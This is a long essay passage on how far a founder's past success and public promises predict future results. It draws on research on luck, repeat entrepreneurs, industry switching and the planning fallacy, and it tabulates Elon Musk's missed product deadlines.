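Luck makes it hard to tell good founders from ordinary ones. In a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that under some conditions the very top performers even have lower expected ability than the people just below them.

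*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model in which a person's results depend on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, which varies by situation. If ability varies less than this effect does, an enormous success mainly shows that the person was in a situation where small leads snowball. Those situations also magnify early luck, so results in them are a poor guide to ability.

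A made-up case with 2,000 founders shows how selection can make luck look like skill. Half work in steady markets, where a company's size depends mostly on the founder's skill and no company gets very large. The other half work in snowballing markets such as payments. In each half, 500 founders are skilled and 500 are ordinary.

| Result | Skilled founders | Ordinary founders | Share who are skilled |
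|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million company, steady market | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| $100 million company, snowballing market | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| $100 million company, both markets together | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| $10 billion company, both markets together | 12 | 10 | 55% |

Someone who knows only the size of a company should think the founder of a $100 million company is more likely to be skilled than the founder of a $10 billion one. That pattern disappears in comparisons of founders within the same kind of market. Among founders in snowballing markets, 55 percent of those with $10 billion companies are skilled, against 50 percent of those with $100 million companies, so the larger success is slightly better evidence of skill.

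Liu and Tsay illustrate the effect with 8,297 acts that appeared in the US Billboard 100 singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 ranked, on average, no higher than between 40th and 45th with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position next time. A lucky group's usual fall back towards the average wouldn't by itself put the top-20 acts behind acts they had just beaten. Liu and Tsay give the Korean singer PSY, whose "Gangnam Style" unexpectedly spread around the world, as an example of a success too unusual to repeat. They also cite research in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less.

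The result for pop singles may not apply to companies, because audiences may tire of an overplayed act in a way that customers don't tire of a payments service. It also depends on how much ability varies. If founders differ in skill as widely as Daniel and Todd suspect people in complex work often do, the dip could be small or absent. The dip also need not be at the top. In Liu and Tsay's own model of academic citations, the misleading range is in the middle, where mediocre papers have benefited from a famous author or a fashionable topic.

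Risk-taking can also make luck look like skill. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm whose results vary most, whatever its average. So in a crowded new industry, the founder who comes first may be the one who took the biggest risk.

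### How much a long record proves

Sustained success is more informative than one hit, but how much more depends on whether each year was a fresh test. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) examines this by simulating an industry of 50 firms. Each new firm has an even chance of being highly skilled, and its performance is its skill plus luck. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10 percent.

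When firms draw new luck every period, the proportion of highly skilled firms keeps rising, even if luck sometimes delivers an enormous windfall. If each firm instead draws its luck once, on entry, and keeps it for life, the proportion still rises as long as such windfalls can't happen. If they can, it rises for a while and then falls back to about 50 percent, where it started, and firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20. Lasting 100 periods takes an extreme level of performance, which only a huge stroke of luck on entry provides.

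Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013) studied the same problem in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, using simulated and real performance data. An observer can correctly estimate the probability that a firm has superior capabilities if the calculation allows for advantages that build on themselves. Under that calculation, a firm that has done well for longer can be less likely to be superior than one that has done well for a shorter time. A winning streak can therefore be evidence of superior capabilities, but its length alone is not a reliable measure of skill.

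Twenty years leading the payments market may therefore amount to little more than one test, which the founder passed early on. Launching a successful company in an unrelated industry would mean passing a second test, though not a completely independent one, because she would start with money, contacts and a reputation that a first-time founder lacks.

*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example of how early success can make later success less informative. Half of the people in the example are of high quality. High-quality people succeed 60 percent of the time at first, and low-quality people 40 percent, so one success raises the chance that someone is of high quality from 50 to 60 percent. Success then provides resources that help both groups, raising their success rates on the next attempt to 70 and 59.5 percent. A second success is now so easy that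 it barely separates the two groups. It raises the chance of high quality only to about 64 percent, compared with 69 percent if the second attempt had been as hard as the first.

A result can be better evidence of a person's quality when it follows a failure. In the same example, high-quality people who fail at first have a 50 percent chance of succeeding next time. If low-quality people who fail have a 20 percent chance, someone who fails and then succeeds has about a 63 percent chance of being high-quality, nearly the same as someone who succeeded twice. If low-quality people have only a 5 percent chance of recovering, that probability rises to 87 percent. So a founder whose first company collapsed, and who built a successful second one with little money and no reputation, may have a more impressive record than a founder who succeeded twice.

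Some evidence from outside the model supports this. Canadian hockey players who reached the National Hockey League without being picked for the junior league scored more points and earned higher salaries than those who had been picked. In an experiment on music downloads, among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality than those that started out popular. The music result is more convincing because an experiment makes it easier to rule out other explanations. In the hockey case, for example, the rejected players may have tried harder.

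This also depends on how noisy the field is. In the Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell contrasts sprinting with trading. Nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres by luck, because even qualifying takes great ability, whereas traders' results vary for many reasons besides skill. He considers start-ups similar to trading and retail closer to sprinting, but this is his judgement rather than a measurement. Measuring how far success persists from one venture to the next requires data on founders.

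Results in a field that is hard to enter are not necessarily a good guide to skill among those who get in. Liu and Tsay call this the paradox of skill. Each round of selection removes the weakest people, so the survivors are all very good and differ little in skill, and luck explains more of the remaining differences in their results. An early study by March found that the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin looked almost random for roughly this reason. The major league hitters in Efron and Morris's data were a similar case. A founder who has beaten hundreds of other well-funded and talented founders is surely able, but her lead over the runner-up may be very weak evidence that she is more skilled.

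Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared the results of US companies from 1965 to 2008 with what chance would produce, to establish how long superior performance must last before randomness stops being a good explanation. A single founder seldom has enough ventures for such a test.

### Listing everyone who made the same bet

A forecaster can usually list everyone who made a similar bet at about the same time, including those who failed, before giving the winner any credit. For the payments founder, the list would include every start-up that tried to move consumer payments online within a few years of hers. Old news coverage, investors' past portfolios and business registrations, such as those Guzman and Stern used, can help identify companies that have since disappeared.

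Suppose the list has 40 founders. The winner's admirers say that she won because she ignored the banks, promised a launch date that everyone called impossible and refused to sell early. The forecaster checks the other 39 and finds that 19 did the same and failed. So 1 of the 20 founders who took her approach succeeded, compared with none of the 20 cautious founders. A difference of one success is no reason to think that her approach helped. If only one other founder had taken her approach, and that founder's company had come a close second, the approach would look much more promising.

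The forecaster should decide what counts as a similar bet before looking at the outcomes, using only information available to outsiders at the time. Otherwise it is easy to keep narrowing the definition until only the winner fits. Describing each company's choices in the same plain words also helps, because labels like "visionary" and "reckless" can reflect how a bet turned out.

The same method works for the robot. Other founders have promised a household robot within a year or so, and some of them had also built a successful company in another industry. If most of these previously successful founders missed their dates, this founder's success with a payments company is a poor reason to expect her to meet hers. Founders whose robots never appeared are the hardest to find, since they have usually taken down their websites.

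## Whether founders who succeeded once succeed again

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) examined how founders did with their later companies, including those that failed. It followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 venture-backed companies, which they had joined between 1986 and 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to go public, by December 2007.

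Only 708 of the founders started more than one company in the data. They account for 1,037 later ventures, with a company counted once for each of its founders. Gompers and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success, adjusting for industry, year, location, the company's age and stage, and its investors' experience.

| | Each founder counted separately | Each company counted once | Each company counted once, same investors |
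|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded last time | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |
| Failed last time | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| First company | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |

The middle column counts a company as having a successful founder if anyone on the founding team had succeeded before. The last column compares companies backed by the same venture firm, because successful founders may attract better investors. A previous success is associated with a success rate roughly 8 to 14 percentage points higher in every column.

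People often quote success rates of 18 percent for first-time founders and 20 percent for those who failed before. Josh Lerner, one of the co-authors, gives those figures in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, and they appear to come from an earlier working paper. A January 2009 draft by Gompers and colleagues already gives 21 and 22 percent.

Experience alone made little difference. Repeat founders did about 4 points better than first-timers, but nearly all of that advantage came from those who had succeeded before. This doesn't prove that people learn nothing from failure, because not everyone gets a second try. In the raw counts, about 12 percent of founders whose first company succeeded appear in the data again, compared with about 7 percent of those whose first company failed. Gompers and colleagues suspect that investors refuse to back the weakest of the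 failed founders, which would make those who return better than the typical failed founder. They also suspect that the very best founders never return because they are too rich or too busy, which would mean the data understate how much success persists.

Investors don't decide who gets another chance on ability alone, either. *Financing the Next VC-Backed Startup*, a 2025 working paper, compares men and women who co-founded the same company. After a failure, the women were 22.5 percent less likely than the men to found another venture-backed company.

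### What one success is worth

A 20.9 percent chance is odds of about 1 to 3.8, and a 30.3 percent chance is odds of about 1 to 2.3. One success therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

The same two figures give a value for k, the number of imaginary earlier attempts in the shrinkage formula. With a base rate of 20.9 percent, one success in one attempt has to produce 30.3 percent:

(0.209 × k + 1) / (k + 1) = 0.303

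The solution is a k of about 7.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in founders' true success rates. On this estimate, founders differ in skill somewhat more than the earlier illustrative k of 10 implied. A founder would have a 38 percent chance of success with her next company after two successes in a row, 44 percent after three and 49 percent after four, so she would need five to pass 50 percent.

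The formula predicts that a founder with one failure has an 18 percent chance of succeeding next time, but the observed figure was 21.8 percent. The screening that Gompers and colleagues describe could explain the higher figure, since failed founders who get funded again are a select group. The value of k could also be too low. In the formula, the estimates after one success and after one failure differ by 1 / (k + 1). The observed difference is 8.5 points, which gives a k of about 11.

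The data are too imprecise to show which is right. The estimated effect of a previous success has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points. Across that range, k falls from about 36 to 6.

| Record | k = 6 | k = 7.4 | k = 11 | k = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 | 18% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 1 success in 1 | 32% | 30% | 27% | 23% |
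| 2 successes in 2 | 41% | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 successes in 5 | 57% | 53% | 46% | 31% |

The last row is an extrapolation. The 708 repeat founders averaged only about one and a half later ventures each, so the sample can contain very few long streaks. The estimate for long streaks therefore depends on the formula's assumptions that skill varies smoothly among founders and stays the same from one company to the next. If a small group of founders is far better than the rest, five successes should count for more than the table shows.

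Still, the study is evidence against the purest version of that idea. In the earlier example, where 1 founder in 100 was exceptional, one success raised the forecast only from 21 to 22 percent. The rise to 30 percent in the study is much larger, so either good founders are much more common than 1 in 100 or succeeding once makes it easier to succeed again.

Going public is also a different outcome from delivering a good product on time, and a company can do either without the other. If a forecaster applies the multiplier of 1.6 anyway, the payments founder's record raises the illustrative 50 percent chance that the robot ships at all to about 62 percent. With one in five of the robots that ship arriving on time, the chance that it ships within twelve months rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

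### Starting in the right industry at the right time

Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues used differences like this to split each repeat founder's first result into two parts. They attributed the part predicted by the success rate of one-time founders in the same industry and year to market timing. They called the rest managerial skill, though it also includes the quality of the idea and anything else that set the company apart from its peers. By this measure, someone who succeeded with a computer company founded in 1985 had poor timing and excellent management, while someone who failed with one founded in 1983 had good timing and poor management.

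Founders' timing and management at their first company both predicted how their next one would do. Founders in the top quarter for timing had a 30.5 percent chance of success with their next company, compared with 23.7 percent for those in the bottom quarter. For management, the figures were 30.5 and 23.4 percent.

Gompers and colleagues argue that good timing is a skill rather than luck, because founders who had started in a favourable industry and year tended to do so again. But this tendency shrinks by about three-quarters when they adjust for the year in which the later company started, and it is no longer distinguishable from zero when they also adjust for its industry. The last test is severe, because it removes most of the founder's choice from the comparison. Still, someone who started an internet company in 1995 and another in 1998 would look like a good judge of timing even if she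 had just stayed in her field during a boom.

Venture capital firms are a useful comparison because each backs many companies and so has a longer record than any founder. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, studied investments that US firms made between 1961 and 2008. Firms' early success came largely from investing in the right industries and regions at the right times. They often kept investing there, and conditions stayed favourable for long periods. But when firms with early success moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than other firms.

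A finding by Gompers and colleagues complicates the discount for hits from boom years such as 1996 in the payments founder's case. They found something close to the opposite, that founders who succeeded in a good year for their industry did better the next time than founders who succeeded in a bad one. By their estimates, a founder whose 1983 computer company failed has about the same prospects as one whose 1985 computer company succeeded. It's hard to believe investors or engineers would rate those two people equally, so the simple straight-line model behind the estimates may be partly responsible for this result.

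A cautious forecaster can look at how other household robot companies founded at about the same time are doing, rather than apply the discount in full or give the founder a bonus for having picked a boom. If their prospects are good, the base rate for that industry and year already includes the benefit of the founder's timing, and adding an allowance for the founder's instincts would count it twice.

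### Reputation and resources

A successful founder could also do better next time because other people expect her to. Engineers join her, customers trust that the company will still be there in five years, and suppliers offer her terms that a stranger wouldn't get. This could happen even if her first success was pure luck.

Gompers and colleagues conclude that a record of good timing probably attracts better staff and customers to a founder's next company. They found that founders with good timing in their first company went on to outperform other companies in the same industry and year, but founders with good management in their first company did not go on to show better timing. A single general talent should have produced both links. They accept that skill may matter, but argue that people's confidence in a founder can enlarge a modest real difference.

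They also checked how much the investors' experience mattered, comparing founders backed by more experienced venture firms with founders backed by less experienced ones.

| | Less experienced investors | More experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Failed last time | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Succeeded last time | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Experienced investors made a large difference to unproven founders and almost none to proven ones. That fits both explanations of repeat success. If proven founders are more skilled, anyone can identify them from their public record, and if they merely have a good name, they can find staff and customers without an investor's help. Either way, a famous investor's backing adds little evidence about the payments founder, though it would add much more about an unknown one.

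Among venture capital firms, the evidence for reputation is stronger. Nanda and colleagues found that each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on all its later investments, against an average of about 20 percent. In the shrinkage formula, this gives a k of a little over 50, so a forecaster learns much less about an investor from one investment than about a founder from one company. About half of the advantage disappeared when they compared investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage. The advantage also faded with time and was more or less gone after a firm's 60th investment.

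They then replaced each firm's early record with that of other investors who had backed similar companies in the same places at the same time. These investors' record predicted the firm's later success just as well as its own did. The firm's own talent for choosing or advising companies could not have produced that result, because the other investors' record does not reflect it. Early success did change the deals a firm could get. Successful firms joined larger groups of investors and moved towards later funding rounds, when it is easier to see which companies will do well. Adjusting for those changes removed most of the remaining advantage.

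*What Makes a Venture Capitalist Successful?* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) tracks the careers of 100,000 people at US venture firms. Five percent of the investors made 90 percent of the profits. Investors' backgrounds before they entered the industry helped predict who would be in that group, which suggests that some of the difference is there from the start. But public recognition itself also gave investors access to the deals that kept them in it.

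EU-Startups' *Serial founders are in demand* (2023) cites PitchBook data showing that founders who have started companies before raise around 2.5 times as much as first-time founders in the earliest rounds, and 3.4 times as much after that. But Gompers and colleagues found that, in the earlier period they studied, venture firms did not value previously successful founders' companies more highly than other founders' companies, after adjusting for age, stage and industry. Investors were getting a better chance of success without paying more, and the researchers could not explain why the founders accepted that.

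The distinction between skill and reputation matters most when the forecaster considers what could go wrong. If the main risk is that the robot company runs out of money or can't hire enough engineers, the founder's record helps either way. If the main risk is that the robot's hands can't reliably pick up a wet glass, her reputation helps only through the people she can recruit to work on it. The forecaster can also check whether her reputation has attracted money and people. Once the company has raised $500 million and hired a respected robotics team, the forecaster should judge the money and the team directly and give her reputation little further credit.

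Fame may also hurt later performance. Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied chief executives who had won prestigious business awards. After the award, their companies did worse than before, and worse than similar companies whose chief executives had not won. The winners were paid more and spent more time on outside activities such as board seats and writing books. Some decline is to be expected, since awards follow unusually good results, and the comparison with similar companies is meant to allow for that. But the matching may have missed something. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse* reports that the researchers concede charisma, for instance, might both attract the press and go along with more volatile results.

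### Serial founders of ordinary businesses

Among the majority of businesses, which never raise venture capital, repeat founders' advantage looks larger. In *The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs*, Shaw and Sørensen (2019) used Danish data from 2001 to 2013 and found that the firms of people who had opened more than one business had 98 percent higher sales and were 49 percent more productive than the firms of people who had opened only one. The study covered about 215,000 firms, most of them small, and repeat founders' second firms sold 55 percent more on average than their first (Walsh, 2019, *When Starting Companies, Experience Matters*). Shaw argues that the founders must have been learning, since luck doesn't repeat. In *The Impact of Firm Performance on Macroeconomic Outcomes*, De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2024) find that owners of multiple firms are three times more likely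 to own high-growth ones.

These numbers are big, but they come from a different comparison than the one we need for the payments founder. The Danish study compares people who opened a second business with people who didn't, and some people don't open a second because the first went badly. According to Walsh, 84 percent of the founders with more than one company were still running a successful first business after opening their second. Much of the gap could therefore be a difference between people with a thriving business and everyone else. A thriving first business can also pay for a bigger second one.

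The result for second firms doesn't hold everywhere, either. In *Serial Entrepreneurship in China*, a 2019 set of research slides, repeat founders' first firms were more productive than those of one-time founders, but their second firms were less productive than their first. The proposed explanation is that the first firm makes it easier to finance the second, so founders can start it with a weaker idea. This would be a reason for some caution about the robot, because a founder with $1 billion from payments can pursue a project that no outsider would have funded, and its existence is then weaker evidence that it's any good.

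### Moving to a different industry

The payments founder is changing fields, unlike most of the founders behind the 30 percent figure. In Gompers and colleagues' data, 61 percent of later ventures were in the same industry as the founder's first one, using nine broad categories. Of the founders who started in biotechnology and healthcare, 77 percent stayed there, as did two-thirds of those who started in internet and computers. About half of those who started in communications and electronics moved into internet and computers, a related field. Only six of the 1,037 later ventures belonged to founders who had started in financial services, so the study provides almost no direct evidence about a founder moving from payments to household robots.

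JP Eggers of New York University and Lin Song of the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing studied what happens when repeat founders change industry, using a survey of Chinese founders and a sample of US companies with venture funding. NYU Stern's *New Research Shows that Switching Industries is Costly for Serial Entrepreneurs* describes their findings. About 46 percent of the repeat founders in China changed industry, as did 54 percent in the US. Those who switched did worse than those who stayed, whether or not their previous company had succeeded. Their companies grew 23 to 31 percent more slowly in the Chinese data, and in the US data they were 18 percent less likely to reach a sale or listing that created value. Founders whose companies had failed were likely to blame outside conditions and change industry, while keeping their own habits of planning and decision-making.

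Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate for someone in the payments founder's position. Suppose that previously successful founders who switch have an 18 percent lower chance of going public than those who stay, and that 61 percent stay. For the average to come out at 30.3 percent, the ones who stay need a chance of about 33 percent and the ones who switch about 27 percent. Against a base rate of 20.9 percent, the switcher's success multiplies her odds by about 1.4 instead of 1.6, and the 50 percent chance that the robot ships at all becomes 58 percent. (The studies used different categories and different definitions of success, so the exact figures don't deserve much trust.)

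Machine-learning studies of start-up success haven't helped much with this question. *What Matters Most?* (2025), a meta-analysis of such studies, ranks information about founders and teams relatively low among the useful predictors. It attributes the low ranking to the studies' crude measures, such as the number of founders, the rank of their university and whether they have sold a company before. A data field that records only "prior exits" doesn't distinguish a sale in the same industry from a sale in an unrelated one.

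The skill that carries over best from one project to another might be judging other people's ideas. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to videos of new acts, then compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. Creators judged other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own acts, whose success they overestimated. In a separate laboratory experiment, people randomly assigned to generate ideas were better at spotting the best of four product ideas than people assigned to write criteria for evaluating ideas.

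The creators' advantage weakened among those whose poor ideas had succeeded with audiences anyway, so a founder whose mediocre product took off for other reasons may have learned the wrong lessons from it. Moving into management could also be a problem. Lee (2016) reports that most of the managers in the circus study had previously been creators, yet they still tended to undervalue unconventional acts. Someone who has spent ten years running a large payments company may judge new ideas more like a manager than a creator.

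People can also underrate their own ideas. In five experiments, Berg (2019) found that participants tended to rank their most promising early idea too low. Because people can err in either direction, a forecaster can't correct for a founder's bias by marking down all her opinions of her own plans.

All of this evidence concerns how good or popular an idea will be, and circus acts are very different from household robots. But it suggests that the payments founder's opinion of a rival's robot is probably more reliable than her opinion of her own, and that several other hardware founders, asked separately, could judge her robot's prospects better than she or her investors can.

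None of these studies tested whether successful founders meet their target dates. The closest evidence comes from Gompers and colleagues, who measured how long companies took to go public after their first round of venture funding, which depends on the stock market as well as the founder. Founders with a previous success were more likely to take a company public. But among companies that went public, repeat founders took about as long as first-timers, and a previous success made no detectable difference to the timing.

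## Why founders who deliver still miss their dates

A founder can be very likely to build what she promises and still rarely finish by the date she gave. If she eventually delivers 80 percent of what she announces, but only one delivery in ten is on time, her next dated claim has an 8 percent chance of coming true (80 percent times 10 percent). An investor who knows only the 80 percent figure and applies it to the dated claim will overestimate its chance by a factor of ten.

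Stubbornness can improve a founder's record of delivering but worsen her record of delivering on time. A project in trouble ends in either cancellation or a long delay, so a founder who refuses to cancel turns would-be failures into late successes.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, is a useful case because he has publicly set dates for many projects and has finished several that experts doubted.

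### Rockets

In April 2011 Musk announced Falcon Heavy, a rocket made of three Falcon 9 boosters side by side. According to SpaceRef's *SpaceX Announces Launch Date for the World's Most Powerful Rocket*, a copy of the company's press release, the rocket would reach its California launch site by the end of 2012 and lift off "soon thereafter". It first flew in February 2018, from Florida. By then SpaceX had dropped a fuel-sharing system between the boosters that it had advertised as a world first.

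Musk's last date for the launch was accurate. Meyer (2018) reported in *SpaceX's Biggest Rocket Ever Has a New Date for Its First Launch* on 29 January that Musk hoped to fly in just over a week, and the rocket flew eight days later.

Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is building to reach the Moon and Mars, has slipped further. In September 2017 Musk planned to send two cargo missions to Mars by 2022 (Solomon 2017, *‘I Can’t Think of Anything More Exciting.’*). Two years later, at an event in front of a prototype in Texas, he said he wanted to reach orbit in less than six months, an estimate he called "accurate to within a few months", SpaceNews reported. GeekWire reported from the same event that the first orbital flight with a crew could come as early as 2020.

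Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, seven years to the day after that speech. It reached orbit again in November, on a flight described by Dinner (2026) in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. Even if we count the March 2024 test flight, which came close to orbital speed on a path that SpaceX had deliberately kept short of orbit, Starship took four and a half years instead of six months. The Mars missions have not happened, and Jones (2026) notes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still has "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can carry them out.

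Musk's missed dates don't make him a poor bet on whether something will work. SpaceX landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. Blue Origin, the next company to land one, did so in November 2025.

### Self-driving cars

Musk has promised self-driving Teslas nearly every year since 2015. These are some of the dates.

| When he spoke | What would happen | By |
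|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About the end of 2017 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving | End of 2019 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a human | End of 2021 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 |
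| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 |
| December 2026 | Driverless systems working everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 |

Musk missed the first six deadlines, and with less than four weeks left he is certain to miss the seventh. Tesla's driverless ride service now covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Tesla's 3 December shareholder meeting. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, described most of the service areas as small parts of their cities, where the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways.

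Still, Tesla does now run cars with nobody at the wheel, which many people thought it never would with cameras alone. But it hasn't delivered the car Musk described to buyers, which would take its owner anywhere while the owner slept. Lambert reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, now expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Even then, owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only inside the fleet's zones.

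Six weeks after Elluswamy gave that answer, Musk told shareholders he was 99 percent confident that the system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that this was a personal forecast, not company guidance, and that regulators, insurers and courts in each country would also have to act. "Work" is also ambiguous, because software could work in a country that doesn't allow anyone to use it.

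Musk had also said he was confident or certain in at least six of his missed self-driving forecasts, including one from February 2019 to which he added, "That is not a question mark." If the six forecasts had been independent and each had really had a 90 percent chance of coming true, the chance of missing them all would have been one in a million. They weren't independent, because a single mistake about how hard driving is could explain every miss. But his latest self-driving forecast depends on the same judgement, so the misses count heavily against it, though less against his next rocket date.

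### Measuring the slip

The slip factor is the time something took divided by the time promised. The table below gives it for eight of Musk's claims. Each promise is interpreted generously, so "next year" means 31 December of that year, and Falcon Heavy is allowed three months after its arrival at the launch site. For things Musk has not delivered, the time taken is counted up to 5 December 2026.

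| Claim | Made in | Months promised | Months taken | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab (robotaxi with no steering wheel) in production | October 2024 | 26 | 18 | 0.7 |
| Tesla Semi (electric lorry) in production | November 2017 | 26 | 59 | 2.3 |
| Falcon Heavy launched | April 2011 | 24 | 82 | 3.4 |
| Starship in orbit | September 2019 | 6 | 84 | 14 |
| Cargo sent to Mars | September 2017 | 63 | 110, undelivered | at least 1.7 |
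| New Tesla Roadster (sports car) in production | November 2017 | 38 | 109, undelivered | at least 2.9 |
| Complete autonomy | December 2015 | 24 | 131, undelivered | at least 5.5 |
| People aboard Starship | September 2019 | 15 | 86, undelivered | at least 5.7 |

Musk met the date he gave for the Cybercab, though production was very slow. When he gave that date, he admitted that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames".

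The four projects he delivered took a median of about 2.9 times as long as he forecast. That figure understates his delays because it leaves out projects that are still unfinished, sometimes for decades. All four of his undelivered projects are already late, and they get later every month. Counting the time they have taken so far raises the median for all eight to about 3.2, and the true median must be at least that.

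Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients in a trial are still alive at the end of it. Their standard method counts each unfinished case up to the point it has reached and then drops it from the group. Using that method on these eight claims gives about a 55 percent chance that a claim slips by a factor of more than 3.4. The delivered claims alone would suggest 25 percent, since only Starship's orbit slipped by more. (Eight claims are very few, and both figures could easily be well off.)

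One of Musk's eight claims in the table came true on time, and that 12.5 percent rate will stay the same whether or not he delivers the four unfinished projects. If he eventually delivers them, he will have delivered everything in the table, one-eighth of it on time. If he never does, he will have delivered half, and a quarter of that half on time.

The eight claims are also well known, and journalists track broken promises better than kept ones, so the table probably overstates how late Musk's announcements usually are. Several of his short-range dates held up. In January 2025, for example, he said Tesla would launch a paid robotaxi service in Austin that June, and it did, although with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The table is a better guide to ambitious products announced years ahead, which are the claims that matter most to an investor.

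It is not unusual for famously late projects to take about three times as long as planned. Buehler and colleagues open their paper on the planning fallacy with several examples. In 1957, planners expected Sydney's opera house to be finished early in 1963, but it opened in 1973, after about 2.7 times the planned period. The retractable roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium was announced in 1969 for the 1976 games and was in place in 1989, after 2.9 times the planned period. Ordinary projects do better. The thesis students in the same paper took, on average, about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted.

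### Honest optimism

People miss their dates partly because they sincerely expect their plans to work. In one experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 percent were about possible future problems, and 1 percent were about problems that had delayed them before. On average the students were 84 percent certain of meeting their predictions, and 44 percent of them did.

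In another experiment, the researchers told some students beforehand that they would compare the predictions with the results. These students were just as over-optimistic as the others, so a wish to look good probably wasn't the cause. Students also knew their own histories, reporting in a classroom survey that they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected. Musk seems to know his record too. In July 2023, he said he had been wrong before and might be wrong again while predicting that Teslas would drive better than humans by the end of that year.

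The bias extends beyond students. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. *Backward planning*, a later paper on ways to reduce the bias, cites studies of personal, academic and work tasks.

Senior executives are also too sure of their forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports a ten-year survey in which financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, predicted stock market returns. They gave ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the actual return, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' prospects, and their companies invested and borrowed more. The study is about returns rather than dates, but finance chiefs are supposed to be cautious,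 so a founder's "99 percent" is unlikely to be more reliable than their ranges.

### Dates that raise money

A founder may also give an early date because it benefits them. The strongest case for this kind of explanation comes from Bent Flyvbjerg's work on large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine projects out of ten and were 28 percent higher on average, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes would go in both directions and shrink as planners learned from them, so promoters were more likely lying to get projects approved.

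That inference is weaker than it looks, because Buehler and colleagues' thesis students had nothing to sell and still made lopsided errors, with almost nobody finishing well ahead of their best guess. Honest planners can also fail to learn, as these students did. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) later argued in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* that planners delude themselves, that promoters competing for money have reasons to deceive, and that delusion and deception can reinforce each other.

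Musk's companies had a motive to announce optimistic dates. Tesla has been selling its self-driving package since 2016, years before the cars could drive themselves, and 刘 puts the number of paying users at 1.7 million. Ehsan writes that autonomy supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value. The penalty for missing a date has been small. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit in which investors accused Musk of misleading them about self-driving, and accepted Tesla's argument that his statements were "puffery", meaning vague corporate optimism.

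A motive doesn't prove that Musk gave dates he didn't believe, and nobody outside his companies can easily find out. Optimistic dates could also be common without anyone lying. If investors choose among ten robot start-ups partly by how soon each expects to ship, they will tend to fund the founders who most underestimate the time they need. Flyvbjerg has called the equivalent in public works "survival of the unfittest". The payments founder may therefore sincerely believe her twelve-month estimate, yet be in the public eye partly because it was shorter than someone else's forty.

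A founder's motive matters to a forecaster mainly because it can change with the audience. Minutes after his 99 percent forecast, Musk was much more cautious when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, warning that "the taxi life is a hard life" and that the company had to be careful about expanding. When a founder gives different answers to shareholders, engineers and customers, the best one to use is usually the one that would hurt her most if it were wrong. Elluswamy's narrower date, with its conditions about zones and fleets, is a better starting point than Musk's.

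### Whether a bold date speeds up the work

Some people defend impossible dates as a management tool. They argue that a rocket promised in two years and delivered in seven would have taken ten if the founder had set an honest date.

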